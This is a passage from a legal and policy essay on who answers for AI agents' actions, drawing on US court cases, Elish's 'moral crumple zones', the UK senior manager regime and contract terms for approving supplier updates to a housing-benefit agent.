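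Where the browser runs therefore matters to the agency. If the agent runs on a clerk's computer, the agency or the clerk is probably entering the landlord register, and would have to answer for ignoring the owner's ban. If the browser runs on the supplier's servers, those servers contact the register directly, and the supplier can't rely on the same reasoning. OpenAI could not easily have relied on it in the Medicare case either, even under US law, because it was running the agent itself. The court also left open claims based on other laws, such as contract law or the law on interference with property.

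The simplest solution is to ask the register's owner for permission, since saving a few phone calls is little reason for a public agency to risk breaking hacking laws.

### Questions the cases leave open

In each case, the software did roughly what its operator had set it up to do. The chatbot answered a question, Workday's tools allegedly rejected candidates, and Comet shopped online. None of the rulings decides who pays when an agent does something that nobody asked for and its provider couldn't reasonably have predicted.

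They also don't settle what a human approval changes. Mobley's strongest facts are rejections in the middle of the night, when probably nobody was reviewing them, but in file 4127 a person approved the mark. A supplier could argue that Lund made the decision, much as Workday argues that its customers do. If courts accepted nine-second approvals as decisions, suppliers could protect themselves by adding a "Confirm" button.

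The two American cases differ on who answers for what the software does. In Mobley, the supplier may, while in Amazon, the user does. The cases involve different laws, so both rulings can be correct. A single click by a recruitment agent could therefore count as the supplier's act under discrimination law and the employer's under hacking law. The courts have not yet settled who is responsible for AI agents.

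None of the cases involves a public benefit either.

### Blaming the person who clicked "Approve"

The agency might discipline Lund and consider the matter closed, a danger that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and its makers.

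One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The light only showed that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts emphasised operator error, although the panel had misled the operators. Lund would be in a similar position if her approval screen listed an income of 2,910 with a green tick and no image of the payslip.

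How much blame Lund deserves depends on her working conditions. If she had 40 files a day and could open the payslips with one click, she had time to check them and should have. If the agency gave her 400, she had little more than a minute for each, and careful review would have put her behind. In that case, the agency would probably also have breached its duty under the AI Act to give its overseers the necessary support. An investigation should look at the caseload, the screen and Lund's authority to overturn marks before it looks at her nine-second review.

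The reply to Elish is that people can't get redress unless a named person is responsible. A family that writes to "the system" may get no answer, and when many people each contribute a little to a failure, each can blame someone else. After the 2008 financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The UK then introduced rules that make each senior manager of a bank answerable for a defined part of the business.

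The FCA holds senior managers responsible for their firms' agents in the same way. To penalise a manager for a firm's breach, the FCA must show that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The Paypers adds that the FCA pointed firms to their duty to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. A lending manager who launched the agent despite test results showing frequent misreadings would struggle to argue that the resulting refusals were unforeseeable.

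This regime is a limited model for redress. Senior managers answer to the regulator, so a refused borrower still has to complain to the firm or go to the ombudsman or a court. The regime also doesn't cover benefits agencies. But it meets Elish's objection fairly well, because it puts responsibility on people who can change the budget, the supplier or the number of staff.

The person named to answer for a wrong action therefore need not be the reviewer. The housing-benefit agency could name a senior official who decides whether the agent runs, receives its error rates and can stop it. The family would write to that official, and Lund would still be responsible for reading the files she approves, within the time she has.

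### Who approves an update?

A responsible official needs to know what the agent can do, and a supplier may change that overnight. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) warns that a general right to update a service can give the supplier considerable discretion over changes that affect the customer's legal position. Its example is a retailer that lets an agent check order status but wants to assess separately a feature that lets the agent request refunds. In November 2026, UK regulators told ministers that they expect firms offering personal AI agents to assess later product changes as well as the launch version.

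The Legal 500 recommends that the contract specify which changes require notice, testing or prior approval. For the housing-benefit agent, the terms might look like this:

| Supplier's update | What the contract could require |
|---|---|
| Security fix that doesn't change what the agent does | Prompt notice |
| New version of the language model | Advance notice, and a successful test on closed files |
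| Access to a new source, such as payroll data | A data protection review and the official's approval |
| Removal of the approval gate before "Save" | The official's approval after a new legal assessment |
| Ability to close claims or write to applicants | Off by default; a separate decision to turn it on |

A new model version is worth testing even if the supplier calls it an improvement, because it might read identity cards better but weekly payslips worse. A large enough change could also bring an older agent under the AI Act's high-risk rules, or possibly under the new product liability rules. The contract should therefore require the supplier to say whether it considers the update substantial.

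The agency often has no contract with the model developer, which may withdraw a version the agent depends on. The agent provider has to pass on any warning of a withdrawal, so it needs similar terms with the developer. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the AI Act already requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs.

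The contract should also specify who can suspend a feature and what happens to files in progress. If someone stops the agent after it has marked 25 of the day's 40 files, a caseworker should check those 25 marks before any letters based on them go out. The Legal 500 also advises agreeing on which records each party can see.

The parties also have to agree on who pays. Suppose the supplier installs a new model without approval, and it causes 100 wrongful refusals before anyone notices. Each refusal costs the agency 900 in compensation and staff time, for a total of 90,000. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fee of 50,000, the agency bears the other 40,000, even though the supplier broke the agreement. The agency could ask for a higher limit for unapproved changes. The contract doesn't reduce what the agency owes the families, who never signed it.

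A small agency may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, but it can still limit the agent's account in the portal without the supplier's consent. If an update then adds the ability to close claims, the agent still cannot close them in the portal.
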